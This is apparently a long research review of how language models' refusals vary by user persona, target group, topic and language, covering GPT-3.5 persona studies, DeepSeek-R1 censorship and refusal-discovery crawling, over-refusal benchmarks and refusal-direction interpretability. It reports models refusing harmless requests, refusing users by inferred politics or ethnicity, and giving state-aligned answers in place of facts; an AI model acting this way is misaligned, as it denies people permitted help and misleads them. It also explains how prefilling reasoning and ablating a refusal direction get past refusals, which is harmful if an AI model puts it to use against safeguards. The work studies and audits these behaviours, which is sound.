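|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban | −0.054 | Vietnamese | −0.132 |
| Colombian | −0.212 | Japanese | −0.149 |
| Mexican (María) | −0.226 | Korean | −0.173 |
| Puerto Rican | −0.227 | Chinese | −0.186 |
| Mexican (Diego) | −0.280 | Indian | −0.211 |

The Cuban-American and Vietnamese-American personas are each at the top of their columns. In a 2020 poll, 58% of Cuban-Americans identified with the Republican party, while 65% of other Hispanics leaned Democratic. In another survey, Vietnamese-Americans were the only Asian-American group with a Republican majority.

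The Cuban result is stronger than the Vietnamese one. The two Mexican personas differ by 0.054, which roughly indicates how much scores vary between biographies of the same nationality. The Cuban persona scores 0.158 above the next Hispanic one, about three times that difference. The Vietnamese persona scores only 0.017 above the Japanese one, so its position could easily be due to chance. Each nationality except Mexican has just one biography, so even the Cuban result could come from some other detail in the text. The Cuban score is also below zero, meaning GPT-3.5's refusals for this persona looked slightly more like those for liberals than for conservatives.

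For football fans, the researchers compared each team's score with the politics of its real supporters and found a correlation of 0.42. GPT-3.5 treated fans of the Dallas Cowboys, who are among the most conservative in the league, much like declared conservatives. With 32 teams, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from roughly 0.08 to 0.67, so the two are probably related, but the supporters' politics accounts for only about 18% of the variation in scores.

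The model may also be responding to the city in a team's name. Two cities have two teams each, so comparing teams within those cities gives a small check. Among fans who identify with a party, 47% of Los Angeles Rams fans are Republican, compared with 41% of Los Angeles Chargers fans. The figures are 40% for the New York Jets and 38% for the New York Giants. Both pairs' scores fall in the same order as these percentages, but that would happen by chance one time in four.

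### The Chargers and the problem of extremes

GPT-3.5 refused Chargers fans more often than fans of any other team, which gave the paper its title. Compared with Philadelphia Eagles fans, it refused them 5% more on requests for restricted information, 7% more on requests about conservative policies and 10% more on requests about liberal ones.

Even if GPT-3.5 treated all 32 teams alike, one would have the highest refusal rate by chance. If it refused each restricted request half the time, each team's rate over 2,250 tries would have a standard error of about 1 percentage point, and the highest and lowest rates would differ by about 4 points on average. Differences between the biographies would widen the range further.

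The Chargers had the highest refusal rate for all three kinds of request. If the three rankings were independent, the chance of one team ranking first in all three would be about 1 in 1,000. But the same five biographies produced all three rankings, so one unusual biography could have raised the team's rate each time. To check this, the researchers would need new Chargers biographies, preferably written by someone who doesn't know the first result, rather than more conversations with the same ones.

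The small number of biographies matters less for declared politics, where the differences are around 30 points, than for age, ethnicity and gender. The statistical tests use an *F-statistic*, which compares differences between groups with the variation expected by chance, so a value near 1 is no sign of a difference. For the two kinds of policy request, declared politics had F-values of 253 and 372. On the same requests, the overall tests for age, ethnicity and gender gave values no higher than 11, and the highest value for any two groups compared directly was 26, for Asian-American and White personas. According to the paper's summary, some identities and even sports fandom can change refusals about as much as a direct statement of ideology. On political requests, however, the average effects of age, ethnicity and gender were much weaker than those of declared politics.

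The judge is another possible source of error. The researchers had GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, decide whether each response answered the request, and told it to count a change of subject as a refusal. The judge saw the request and the response but not the biography, so random mistakes would shrink the gap between personas rather than create one. However, a persona might also change the style of a refusal, which could make it harder to recognise. Stock refusal phrases were less common for every group of football fans than for a user with no biography.

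### Inferred politics or something else in the biography

Li and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT appears to infer a user's likely politics and adjust its refusals. Declared liberals and conservatives had opposite patterns of refusals, which the simplest alternative, that some word in a biography makes the model more cautious, cannot explain. Single words can shift refusal rates by themselves, but added caution would raise refusals of liberal and conservative policies alike.

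But those opposite patterns could also arise without any inference. One conservative persona says she believes in lower taxes and defending "the rights of the unborn". A request from her for free abortion on demand contradicts what she has just written, and GPT-3.5 may simply have reacted to the contradiction.

Age, ethnicity and gender are a better test because the model would have to infer a persona's politics from them, but some biographies already indicate the politics. Diego, the Mexican-American persona with the most liberal score in the table, describes a passion for community activism and immigrant rights. A Black persona makes art about social justice, while a White one grew up around rodeos in Texas and bakes pies for community events. GPT-3.5 wrote these biographies itself, so the stereotypes in them are evidence of what it associates with each group. The refusals, however, may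 show only that the model reacts to activism in a text, regardless of who the activist is.

The requests for restricted information suggest that ethnicity affected refusals through more than the politics GPT-3.5 inferred from it. Overall refusal rates for these requests did not differ significantly between declared liberals and conservatives (F = 1.8), but they did among the four ethnic groups (F = 32.1), with more refusals for Asian-American personas. If ethnicity mattered only because of inferred politics, declaring the politics should have had at least as large an effect. Younger personas also got more refusals, but this has a more ordinary explanation, since the youngest were 13 to 17 and there is good reason to withhold some information from minors.

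Evidence from other models also suggests that particular words affect refusals. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 open models on simple classification tasks, such as rating how offensive a text is. The models had to label each text as a certain kind of person would, so the persona was not the user. Averaged over the two tasks with sensitive content, "a Black person" had the highest refusal rate (14.7%) and "a White person" the second highest (12.3%), against 4.2% for "an able-bodied person". Black and White Americans tend to vote differently, so inferred politics probably doesn't explain why both rates were high. The models may have refused more often because the prompt mentioned race in a task about offensive language.

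These effects also depended heavily on the model. On the offensiveness task, Llama 2 13B refused 87% of prompts, while the later Llama 3.2 3B refused only 0.1%. Newer models tended to refuse less, but Google's Gemma 2 models refused more than their predecessors. Overall, the choice of model affected refusals most, followed by the task, the persona and the wording of the prompt.

Li and colleagues could have distinguished between these explanations by using plainer biographies that state the user's ethnicity and politics independently. If ethnicity affects refusals only through inferred politics, its effect should largely disappear once the biography states the user's politics.

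### What later studies repeated on current models

Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, used biographies of this kind. Each one gives the user's race, gender, age, education and politics in a line or two, and the 2,700 versions cover every combination. The researchers put them before questions from national election surveys in the United States, Britain and Australia. Most of the open models refused less than 1% of these questions on the first try, but three of the models showed clear differences by stated politics:

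| Model | Conservative users | Neutral users | Liberal users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (an older model) | 34.6% | 33.3% | 21.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 13.5% | 7.0% | 3.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.5% | 11.9% | 16.2% |

A user's stated politics can therefore still affect refusals in current models. But the survey questions don't ask the model to argue for one side, so this experiment could not reproduce the opposite patterns seen in GPT-3.5. It instead found more refusals for conservatives. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused users who stated either political view more often than users who described themselves as neutral.

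Race affected refusals even though every user's politics was stated and varied independently. Llama 3.1 8B refused 43% of questions from Indigenous users and between 25% and 31% from every other group. Its rate for White users was the second lowest of ten. That rate should have been among the highest if the model had inferred that White users were conservative and refused them more often as a result. White users did have the highest rates in Llama 4 Scout and Claude Haiku 5.5, but Indigenous users came a close second in Scout. Inferred politics does not explain all of these differences, and the same label has different effects in different models.

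GPT-6 Luna is the most relevant comparison with GPT-3.5 because OpenAI made both. It refused 2.4% of the questions, and the rate varied by no more than 5 percentage points across the values of any attribute. But its answers still differed between liberal and conservative users, by an average of 0.68 points on a five-point scale of political positions. Someone who looked only at refusals would have concluded that the user's politics hardly mattered.

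In GPT-6 Luna and the other models, a user's stated politics affected answers much more than race, gender, age or education did. This weakens the idea that current models routinely guess a user's politics from their demographics and answer to match. However, *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) found that a model's score on a standard political test partly depends on who it infers is asking. The study varied only the asker's stated identity across 30,990 responses from six frontier models.

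Models can also guess users' politics when asked to. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), models guessed people's politics from their real conversations, and those people tended to rate the guesses as "somewhat" or "very" accurate. This does not show that such guesses affect whether a model refuses.

Later studies have replicated the effect of stated politics on refusals in some current models, and on answers in many. None of them replicated GPT-3.5's opposite patterns of refusal, the ranking by guardrail conservatism or the football result.

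### Refusals that depend on whom a request insults

Refusals can also vary with the group a request is about. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) inserted the names of 41 groups, one at a time, into 800 templates requesting insulting or hateful text, and sent the resulting 32,800 requests to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. They call differences in refusal between groups *selective refusal bias*. For example, a model may refuse to write stereotypes about Mexicans but write them about the French.

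| Attribute | Highest refusal rates | Lowest refusal rates |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Mexican | American, Canadian, French |
| Gender | Transgender men and women | Men, women |
| Religion | Jewish | Taoist |

These are averages across the models. GPT-4o showed no significant difference by gender, but every other combination of model and attribute showed some bias. Because the rest of the request stayed the same, the group's name must have caused the differences. The researchers also replaced "Jews" with "Jewish people" and found no significant change, which suggests the models were reacting to the group rather than the word.

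The models may have learned to associate some groups more strongly with abuse, perhaps because safety training included more examples about them. A high refusal rate is therefore more likely to reflect protection of a group than hostility towards it. Finding out which groups a model would favour if it did not refuse requires a different kind of experiment.

The same protection can cause false positives. Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, audited 21 open models with more than 7 million prompts and responses. One of their datasets, ToxiGen, contains toxic and harmless statements about 13 groups. If one group has more toxic statements than another, a model may refuse it more often for that reason alone. To correct for this, the researchers calculated what each group's refusal rate would be if every group had the same mix:

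$$P_{\text{adj}}(\text{refuse}\mid C)=\sum_{t}P(\text{refuse}\mid C,t)\,P(t)$$

Here $C$ is the group and $t$ is either toxic or harmless. Suppose a model refuses 30% of toxic and 10% of harmless prompts about group A, and 60% of group A's prompts are toxic. The observed refusal rate for group A is 22%. With equal numbers of toxic and harmless prompts, it would be 20%, so the adjustment is 2 points.

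Hasan and Biswas report adjustments of up to 1.16 points in Llama 3 8B and 2.16 points in Teuken, a European model, although their full table shows nothing above 0.88 for Teuken. These numbers measure only how far the correction moved a group's rate, not the differences that remain between groups. Suppose the model refuses 50% of toxic and 25% of harmless prompts about group B, and half of group B's prompts are toxic. The adjustment for group B is zero, yet the model refuses prompts about it nearly twice as often as prompts about group A. Small adjustments mainly show that ToxiGen was already well balanced.

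The differences between groups are larger. Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.6% of ToxiGen's harmless prompts overall, but 11.5% of those about Latinos and 16.3% of those about Jewish people. Llama 3 8B once refused to respond to a person who said they were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that the response might seem discriminatory. The two judge models' estimates of refusals on harmless prompts had a correlation of 0.99, so the choice of judge is unlikely to explain the gap. A language model wrote the dataset, so some statements labelled harmless may be less harmless than others.

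Hasan and Biswas also conclude from their audit that models protect people with disabilities less well than racial and religious groups. Their table supports this mainly for one model, Airavata, which complied harmfully with 9.0% of toxic prompts about mental disability, compared with 4.2% of toxic prompts overall. DeepSeek-R1-7B's rate of harmful compliance was lower for mental disability than for any other group. Hasan and Biswas suggest that safety training data contains too few examples of abuse aimed at disabled people, but acknowledge that they cannot confirm this from the models' behaviour.

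## Mapping the forbidden topics of DeepSeek-R1 and other models

Researchers who compare refusals between users or groups have to choose the requests in advance, so they can test a suspicion but can't find a forbidden subject that nobody thought to include. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tried to get the list of subjects from the model itself. They define this task, *refusal discovery*, as finding all the topics a model refuses to discuss, without using a prepared set of questions or having access to its training data.

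Their main case was DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 is a *reasoning model*, so it normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. The researchers knew that it avoided discussing the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and wanted to know what other topics it avoided.

### How the crawler works

A search engine's crawler follows links from one web page to the next. Rager and colleagues' program does something similar with topics. It starts from a single vague phrase about sensitive subjects and repeats four steps:

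1. The program writes the opening words of the model's response, or of its reasoning, and the model continues with a list of topics to avoid. The program keeps the first ten.
2. It compares the embeddings of the new topics with those it already has and discards duplicates.
3. The model writes six requests for help with each remaining topic, and the program sends them back to it as if they came from a user. The topic counts as refused if at least half of the six fail.
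4. The program picks one of the refused topics at random and uses it to prompt the next list.

The third step is essential because a model continuing someone else's sentence may list topics it wouldn't refuse to discuss. The researchers first tested each topic with a fixed question asking for the model's opinion of it. This caught subjects such as fraud, but it missed refusals that depend on the kind of request, such as one that leaves out necessary information. They solved this problem by having the model write whole requests.

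Six requests are still very few. Suppose a model refuses 20% of requests about a topic. If the six results are independent, the chance that at least three fail is

$$1-\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{6}{k}\,0.2^k\,0.8^{6-k}\approx 0.10$$

About ten out of 100 such topics would end up on the list, although the model usually answers questions about them. The test would also miss about 7% of topics that the model refuses 70% of the time. A broad category with many refused topics is therefore better evidence than any single entry.

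The researchers also ranked topics by sensitivity. They repeatedly prompted the model to pick the more restricted of two topics and converted its choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Rankings from different random pairings agreed fairly well, but they are based on the model's answers about its own limits, which may not match how often it refuses to discuss each topic.

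The method needs access to the start of the model's response. Anthropic's API allowed this in 2025, but the APIs for OpenAI's models, Gemini and Grok did not.

### A check against a published list

Few developers publish the data they use to teach refusals, but Tulu 3's safety data are public and cover 36 topics. Some are obvious, such as violence and fraud. Others involve treating the model as a person, such as asking it to describe a dream. Rager and colleagues ran the crawler on the 8-billion-parameter version with a budget of 1,000 prompts, and compared the crawler with asking the model directly what it refuses.

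| Kind of request | Topics in the safety data | Found by the crawler | Found by asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, false or private content | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Incomplete or confused requests | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Treating the model as a person | 11 | 7 | 7 |
| Questions with no definite answer | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Things the model cannot do | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 36 | 30 | 28 |

The crawler therefore found 30 of the 36 known topics, a recall of 0.83. Asking had a recall of 0.78, which the paper gives as 0.77. The abstract gives the crawler's total as 31 topics, but the detailed results add up to 30, and the paper lists six topics that both methods missed.

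The crawler found only two more topics than asking did. If the methods were equally good, both of those topics would go to the crawler by chance one time in four. Asking also needed fewer prompts. The check shows that a crawl can recover most of a known list, but it is weak evidence that crawling works better than asking. It also measures only recall, not how many of the crawler's other entries were wrong.

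The six missed topics included sharing a challenge and asking for recommendations. Some of these misses may not be failures of the crawler, since a model can be trained to refuse a kind of request and still answer it. But Rager and colleagues acknowledge that the method finds only what a model can describe, so it might miss a kind of request that the model consistently refuses but can't describe.

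### Llama, Claude and DeepSeek

The researchers then crawled three models with undisclosed training data: Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 and a model they call DeepSeek-R1-70B. That name is misleading, because the model is a Llama model that DeepSeek distilled from the full 671-billion-parameter R1 by training it further on R1's outputs.

All three models refused requests about subjects such as fraud, weapons and self-harm. The DeepSeek model also refused 12 groups of topics that are sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party, including Taiwan, human rights, protests, censorship and the COVID-19 pandemic. Llama and Haiku refused none of the 12. Llama's raw list did contain "politics" and "politically sensitive topics", so the DeepSeek model differs from the others in its treatment of China rather than in general caution about politics.

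Asking the DeepSeek model what it refused did not uncover these topics, although asking had worked almost as well as crawling on Tulu 3. This is the best argument for the crawler, because a model's description of its limits may be accurate about weapons and still omit the restrictions an outsider most wants to know about.

DeepSeek-R1-70B began as a Llama model, and Llama answered requests about all 12 groups. The link between these topics and refusal therefore probably came from DeepSeek's further training rather than from the general text Llama had learned from.

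But in *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found almost no censorship in the same model. They gave it 10,030 English questions that the full R1 had censored, and it censored about 15 of them (0.15%). Language may explain part of the difference. Rager and colleagues' program wrote its test requests in Chinese whenever a topic's name contained Chinese characters, as most of the DeepSeek model's topics did. It also asked for help with a topic, whereas Naseh and colleagues asked questions about it. Running both sets of requests in both languages would show which difference matters. Until then, the 12 groups are better read as subjects this model sometimes, but not always, refuses to discuss.

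### Empty reasoning

When DeepSeek-R1-70B refused a request, it usually skipped its reasoning. It opened the reasoning section, closed it at once and gave a stock apology. Rager and colleagues call this *thought suppression*, and they measured how well it predicted refusal in a balanced sample of 300 responses. Empty reasoning came before 96% of the refusals (a recall of 0.96), but only 60% of the responses with empty reasoning were refusals (a precision of 0.60). If half of the 300 responses were refusals, the counts must have been roughly these:

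| | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| Empty reasoning | 144 | 96 |
| Some reasoning | 6 | 54 |

The answers with empty reasoning included short replies to harmless questions and longer ones that followed official Chinese positions. Empty reasoning would be an even less reliable sign of refusal in a sample with fewer refusals. If one response in ten were a refusal and the other rates stayed the same, only about 14% of the responses with empty reasoning would be refusals.

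Skipping the reasoning does not seem to be enough to cause a refusal. When the researchers forced the model to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless requests that it normally answered, it refused only three, including a question about types of tea. The recall of 0.96 more likely arose because training taught the model to respond to certain topics with both empty reasoning and a stock reply. The experiment covered only harmless requests, however, so empty reasoning could still contribute to refusals on sensitive ones.

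Rager and colleagues argue that the reasoning has some causal effect on refusal, based on the scores the model gives to possible next tokens. They subtracted the score of "Okay" from the score of "Sorry" at the start of the answer, with and without the reasoning. The difference without the reasoning was 3.43 times the difference with it, which they interpret as a stronger tendency to refuse. That interpretation is right only if the differences are positive. If removing the reasoning changed the difference from −1 to −3.43, the ratio would be the same, but "Sorry" would have become less likely relative to "Okay". They report the ratio but not the differences, so the three refusals in 100 are easier to interpret.

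Starting the model's reasoning with a few words of agreement had a much more visible effect. The model then gave a detailed account of the Tiananmen protests, a subject on which it normally says it does not know how to respond. The added words both restart the reasoning and express willingness to answer, so the demonstration can't separate the two effects. But it does show that the refusal was not due to ignorance, unlike many of the refusals about unfamiliar names. The protests are well documented, so anyone can check that the model was recalling facts and not inventing them.

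### The retrained model that refused again after compression

Perplexity, an AI search company, tried to remove R1's political censorship by training the model further. According to Naseh and colleagues, the company identified about 300 censored topics and collected 40,000 prompts about them. The model card for the resulting model, *R1 1776*, reports a test on more than 1,000 examples, in which people and language models checked for evasive answers. Perplexity concluded that the model was fully "uncensored".

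Rager and colleagues crawled a 70-billion-parameter version of R1-1776 in two formats. One stored each weight in 16 bits. The other was *quantised*, meaning its weights were rounded to 8 bits each to save memory and computation. The 16-bit version refused none of the sensitive topic groups. The 8-bit version refused 10 of the 12 that DeepSeek-R1-70B had refused, all except protests and subversive content. When asked about Tiananmen Square, the 8-bit version skipped its reasoning and gave the same stock apology as DeepSeek's model.

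Rounding can undo retraining that changed the weights only slightly. Suppose a weight was 0.500 in DeepSeek's model and 0.503 after Perplexity's training. If the compressed format stores only multiples of 0.01, both become 0.50 and the change disappears. The researchers did not test whether this happened in R1-1776, but it would explain why the old behaviour returned so exactly. It would also mean the training had outweighed the link between these topics and refusal without erasing it, much as unlearning can suppress knowledge that remains in a model.

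A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had been serving customers the compressed version but had evaluated the uncompressed one. Perplexity fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. When Naseh and colleagues sent their 10,030 questions to R1-1776 through Perplexity's interface, they found no censorship. They may have tested it after the fix, or used a larger version of the model.

The crawl found the problem, and Rager and colleagues present this as a success for crawling over fixed tests. A fixed test would probably have found it too if Perplexity had run it on the version its customers used, since any list of topics censored in China would include Tiananmen Square. The more important lesson is that a refusal map applies to one version of a model in one format, so someone who downloads a compressed copy can't rely on tests of the original.

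### Censorship without an apology

Naseh and colleagues studied the full R1 with a more conventional method. They took 96 categories from an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet and collected questions about them from Reddit, Twitter and a language model. They then removed every question that any of three American models flagged as harmful. They needed this filter because 83% of the prompts in an existing dataset on Chinese censorship also failed on OpenAI's o3-mini-high, mostly because they asked for something unsafe. Of the remaining questions, they kept the 10,030 that R1 censored.

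R1 explicitly refused only 2.7% of these questions. For the other 97.3%, it skipped its reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China. Asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, it replied that Taiwan had always been part of China and predicted reunification. An audit that counted apologies would have missed nearly all of this. García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) report in *Refusal Steering* that newer models also often give state-aligned answers instead of refusing.

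The 10,030 questions can't be used to measure how often R1 censors, because the researchers selected questions it had censored. To measure that, they had a language model write 30 new questions for each of the 96 categories. R1 censored every question in 66 categories and more than 90% in 86. The lowest rate was 67%, for the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous economic campaign of 1958 to 1962.

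Total refusal rates also don't show which topics each model refuses. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) repeatedly tested models on topics from Wikipedia between July and September 2025. DeepSeek refused 2.5% of the time in English and 2.7% in Chinese, less often than OpenAI's GPT-4.1 at 3.9%. DeepSeek's refusals included freedom of speech in China and the persecution of intellectuals, while refusals by OpenAI's models included American politicians and political disputes.

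Language matters more in some other tests. NIST, the American standards agency, found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. NIST's evaluation of DeepSeek found that the company's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 repeated them at a rate of 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. A crawler that looks for refusals would not have found these responses, because they were answers.

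### Hosted services and downloaded weights

People who used DeepSeek's own service saw another kind of censorship. Fortune (2025) described the service writing paragraphs about human rights violations in Xinjiang, then replacing them with a stock message that suggested another subject. The main model had already answered, so a filter outside it almost certainly replaced the text.

The downloadable R1 weights do not include the outer filter on DeepSeek's service, but Naseh and colleagues still found censorship in the downloadable model. The service therefore combined trained censorship with an outer filter. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) also distinguishes between the two.

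The two observations are not fully consistent. The hosted R1 wrote openly about Xinjiang before the filter activated, while the downloaded R1 gave stock answers to most questions of this kind. Differences in wording, instructions or random sampling could explain this. Fortune also found that smaller distilled versions, run locally, censored far less consistently than the hosted service, which agrees with the low rate that Naseh and colleagues measured.

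Naseh and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, through Microsoft's Azure service. The hosted model censored 13.4% of the 10,030 questions. This figure can't be attributed entirely to V3's weights, because companies that host another developer's model may add their own filters or instructions. It also can't be compared fairly with R1's rate, because the researchers chose the questions because R1 had censored them.

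### Which refusals did the developer intend?

Rager and colleagues acknowledge that a developer may have trained a model to refuse on purpose, or the model may have learned the refusal by accident. Two newer studies of Chinese models offer evidence on this question.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the better controlled study, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the names of the cities and the government, so that each request concerned China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place. They sent the English versions to four Chinese and four American models, among others.

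| Where the activity takes place | Refusal rate, Chinese models | Refusal rate, American models |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| A foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| A fictional place | 28.5% | 0.3% |

Kimi gave a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but when the same request named Chinese cities, it refused and pointed the user to official channels. Only the location changed, so the reference to China must have caused the difference. American models showed a smaller gap in the same direction, perhaps because political activity in China can be dangerous for the person asking. Such a gap therefore doesn't prove censorship by itself.

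The Chinese models also refused more often when a request involved organising people. Among requests that supported the government, the refusal rate rose from 23.6% for expressing an opinion to 53.7% for mobilising others. Among critical requests, it rose from 41.7% to 65.7%. For activities unrelated to politics, organising people added only 8 percentage points to the refusal rate. King, Pan and Roberts had found the same concern with collective action among human censors. Those censors mostly allowed criticism, however, while the models refused about four in ten requests that only expressed it.

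When asked in Chinese to classify the requests instead of carrying them out, three of the four Chinese models correctly labelled 95.2% of the purely critical ones as not mobilising anyone, so their refusals did not come from confusing criticism with mobilisation. The fourth sometimes refused even to classify the requests. A model can therefore represent a distinction that is not reflected in its refusals, which limits what we can infer about its concepts from which requests it refuses.

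When requests were in Chinese, outright refusals depended much less on whether the activity took place in China, but evasive responses rose from 2% of answers to 23%. Liu and colleagues also counted blocks by the hosting platforms as refusals, so their results can't distinguish refusals that come from the model's weights from those imposed by the platform.

Comparing Chinese and American models as groups gave much weaker evidence. The Chinese models' refusal rate exceeded the American models' by 18.4 percentage points more on harmful political requests than on other harmful requests, but randomly reassigning the eight models to the two countries would produce a difference at least this large about 24% of the time. Leaving out two of the American models eliminated the difference. Changing the country named in a request avoids this dependence on the choice of models.

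The other study, Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, deals more directly with government pressure. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, in most cases 100 times each, and found that DeepSeek refused about 36% of the questions in Chinese, while no model from outside China refused more than 2.8%. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so general differences in technology or caution can't fully explain it. The language of the question also mattered less than where the developer was based, which suggests that Chinese training text is not the whole cause.

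Developers in China have a reason to train such refusals. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment before release. ChatGLM, the only one of the study's four Chinese models that predated the rules, had the lowest refusal rate among them, at 10%. Pan and Xu caution that ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain its low rate, and that their study does not show that regulation caused the refusals.

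The training text may also contribute. Waight (2026) argues that state-coordinated media can shape models "indirectly and possibly unintentionally" by entering their training data. This could explain why a model repeats an official view of Taiwan. It is a less convincing explanation for why R1 responds without reasoning first, because ordinary web text contains no such pattern. R1 more likely learned to do this from examples in DeepSeek's later training.

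DeepSeek may not have chosen every subject that R1 avoids, even if it deliberately trained the model to avoid some. Naseh and colleagues tested how far such training spreads by adding a few of R1's censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary reasoning examples and training a small Qwen model on the mixture. With 30 added examples, the model gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. It also censored more answers about Chinese subjects absent from the added examples, and began to skip its reasoning on some science questions. Its scores on mathematics and science tests hardly changed, so ordinary performance tests would not have revealed these side effects.

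A developer could therefore target one topic and cause refusals on several. Pan and Xu found a possible example when they asked DeepSeek for travel advice about Mutianyu, a section of the Great Wall popular with tourists. DeepSeek refused, and they suspect this was because of nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong.

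## Which words push a model towards refusing

DeepSeek's refusal to give travel advice about one part of the Great Wall suggests that a single name can make a model decline a harmless request. Researchers call such false positives *over-refusal*, and several groups have built tests for it. The best-known test, *XSTest* (2023), has 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones and 200 unsafe prompts for comparison. *CourtGuard* (2026) gives the example of a safe prompt about how to "kill a process", which means to stop a computer program. A model that reacts only to the word "kill" would refuse it.

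The prompt set includes unsafe prompts because a model that never refused anything would pass the safe half. One model in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) refused 9.2% of the safe prompts and 76.0% of the unsafe ones, which gives a $d'$ of about 2.0.

OR-Bench applies the same idea to 80,000 prompts. Its main result, as summarised in *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), is that models with stronger safety training also tended to refuse more harmless requests. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) labels the words in each of its 580 prompts that may cause a refusal. These labels are informed guesses and don't measure how much each word contributes.

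*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied over-refusal in 2,390 prompts that students wrote while defending computer networks in a competition. Three older models refused 30.5% of the prompts that contained words such as "exploit" and "payload", and 11.2% of the others. But these words, combined with statements that the user had permission, predicted refusal poorly (AUC 0.57), while embeddings of the whole prompt predicted it better (AUC 0.83).

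These results are compatible because the words were rare. The overall refusal rate was 12.2%, so the share $x$ of prompts containing such words must satisfy

$$30.5x+11.2(1-x)=12.2$$

which gives an $x$ of about 0.05. Only about 13% of the refusals involved one of these words. A word can have a large effect where it occurs and still explain few of a model's refusals. The comparison also can't show that the words caused the refusals, since students who wrote "exploit" were probably working on different tasks from those who didn't.

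### The refusal direction

To measure what one word does, researchers need a finer scale than "refused" or "answered". Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found one inside 13 open chat models. They gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged its activations for each set, and subtracted one average from the other:

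$$r=\bar{x}_{\text{harmful}}-\bar{x}_{\text{harmless}}$$

They did this at many points in the network and kept the difference that controlled refusals best while changing other behaviour least.

Here is an example with two invented numbers per activation. If the harmful average is (6, 3) and the harmless average is (2, 0), the direction $r$ is (4, 3), which has length 5. We find how far along this direction a new prompt lies by multiplying its activation by $r$ entry by entry, adding the products and dividing by 5. The harmful average scores 6.6 and the harmless average 1.6. A new prompt with activation (5, 2) scores 5.2, so it lies closer to the harmful average.

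Arditi and colleagues found that removing the direction from the models' activations sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, while adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying the poses could strain the body. The added direction caused this refusal, not any danger in yoga, so the reason a model gives for refusing is poor evidence of the actual cause.

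Later studies found that refusal involves more than one direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* identified several directions that control refusal independently, as well as "concept cones", which are ranges of directions that also control it. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as declining to help with a crime or to answer an incomplete question. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, which corresponds to an angle of roughly 53 to 66 degrees.

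Pushing the activations along any of the 11 directions nevertheless raised refusals in much the same way. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for missing information. But with the direction for safety refusals removed, the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. A position along one refusal direction can therefore indicate how close a model is to refusing, but not why.

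### Representing harm and deciding to refuse

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues tested whether a model refuses a request only if it represents the request as harmful. They read activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that the chat format adds.

The most informative cases were harmless requests that the models refused. At the end of these requests, the models' activations resembled those for harmless requests they answered, but a few tokens later they resembled those for harmful requests they refused. The models had apparently represented these requests as harmless but refused them anyway.

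The researchers also tested the two explanations by giving a model a harmless request and asking it to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the request could cause harm. A push that makes the model represent the request as harmful should change its answer to "Certainly", while a push that only makes it decline should leave the answer at "No". Pushing along the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", and pushing along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also reports that the harm direction varies more between categories of risk than the refusal direction does, so a refusal may carry less information than the representation of harm behind it.

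Not all models show the same separation. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, reversed 33% of Qwen 2.5 14B's judgements by pushing it along the harm direction. A similar effect in Llama 3.1 8B disappeared under a stricter control. Removing the refusal direction changed the accuracy of OLMo 3 7B's moral judgements by only 2 percentage points, but lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 75% to 60%. Refusal and moral judgement therefore seem to share more of their internal mechanisms in Llama than in OLMo.

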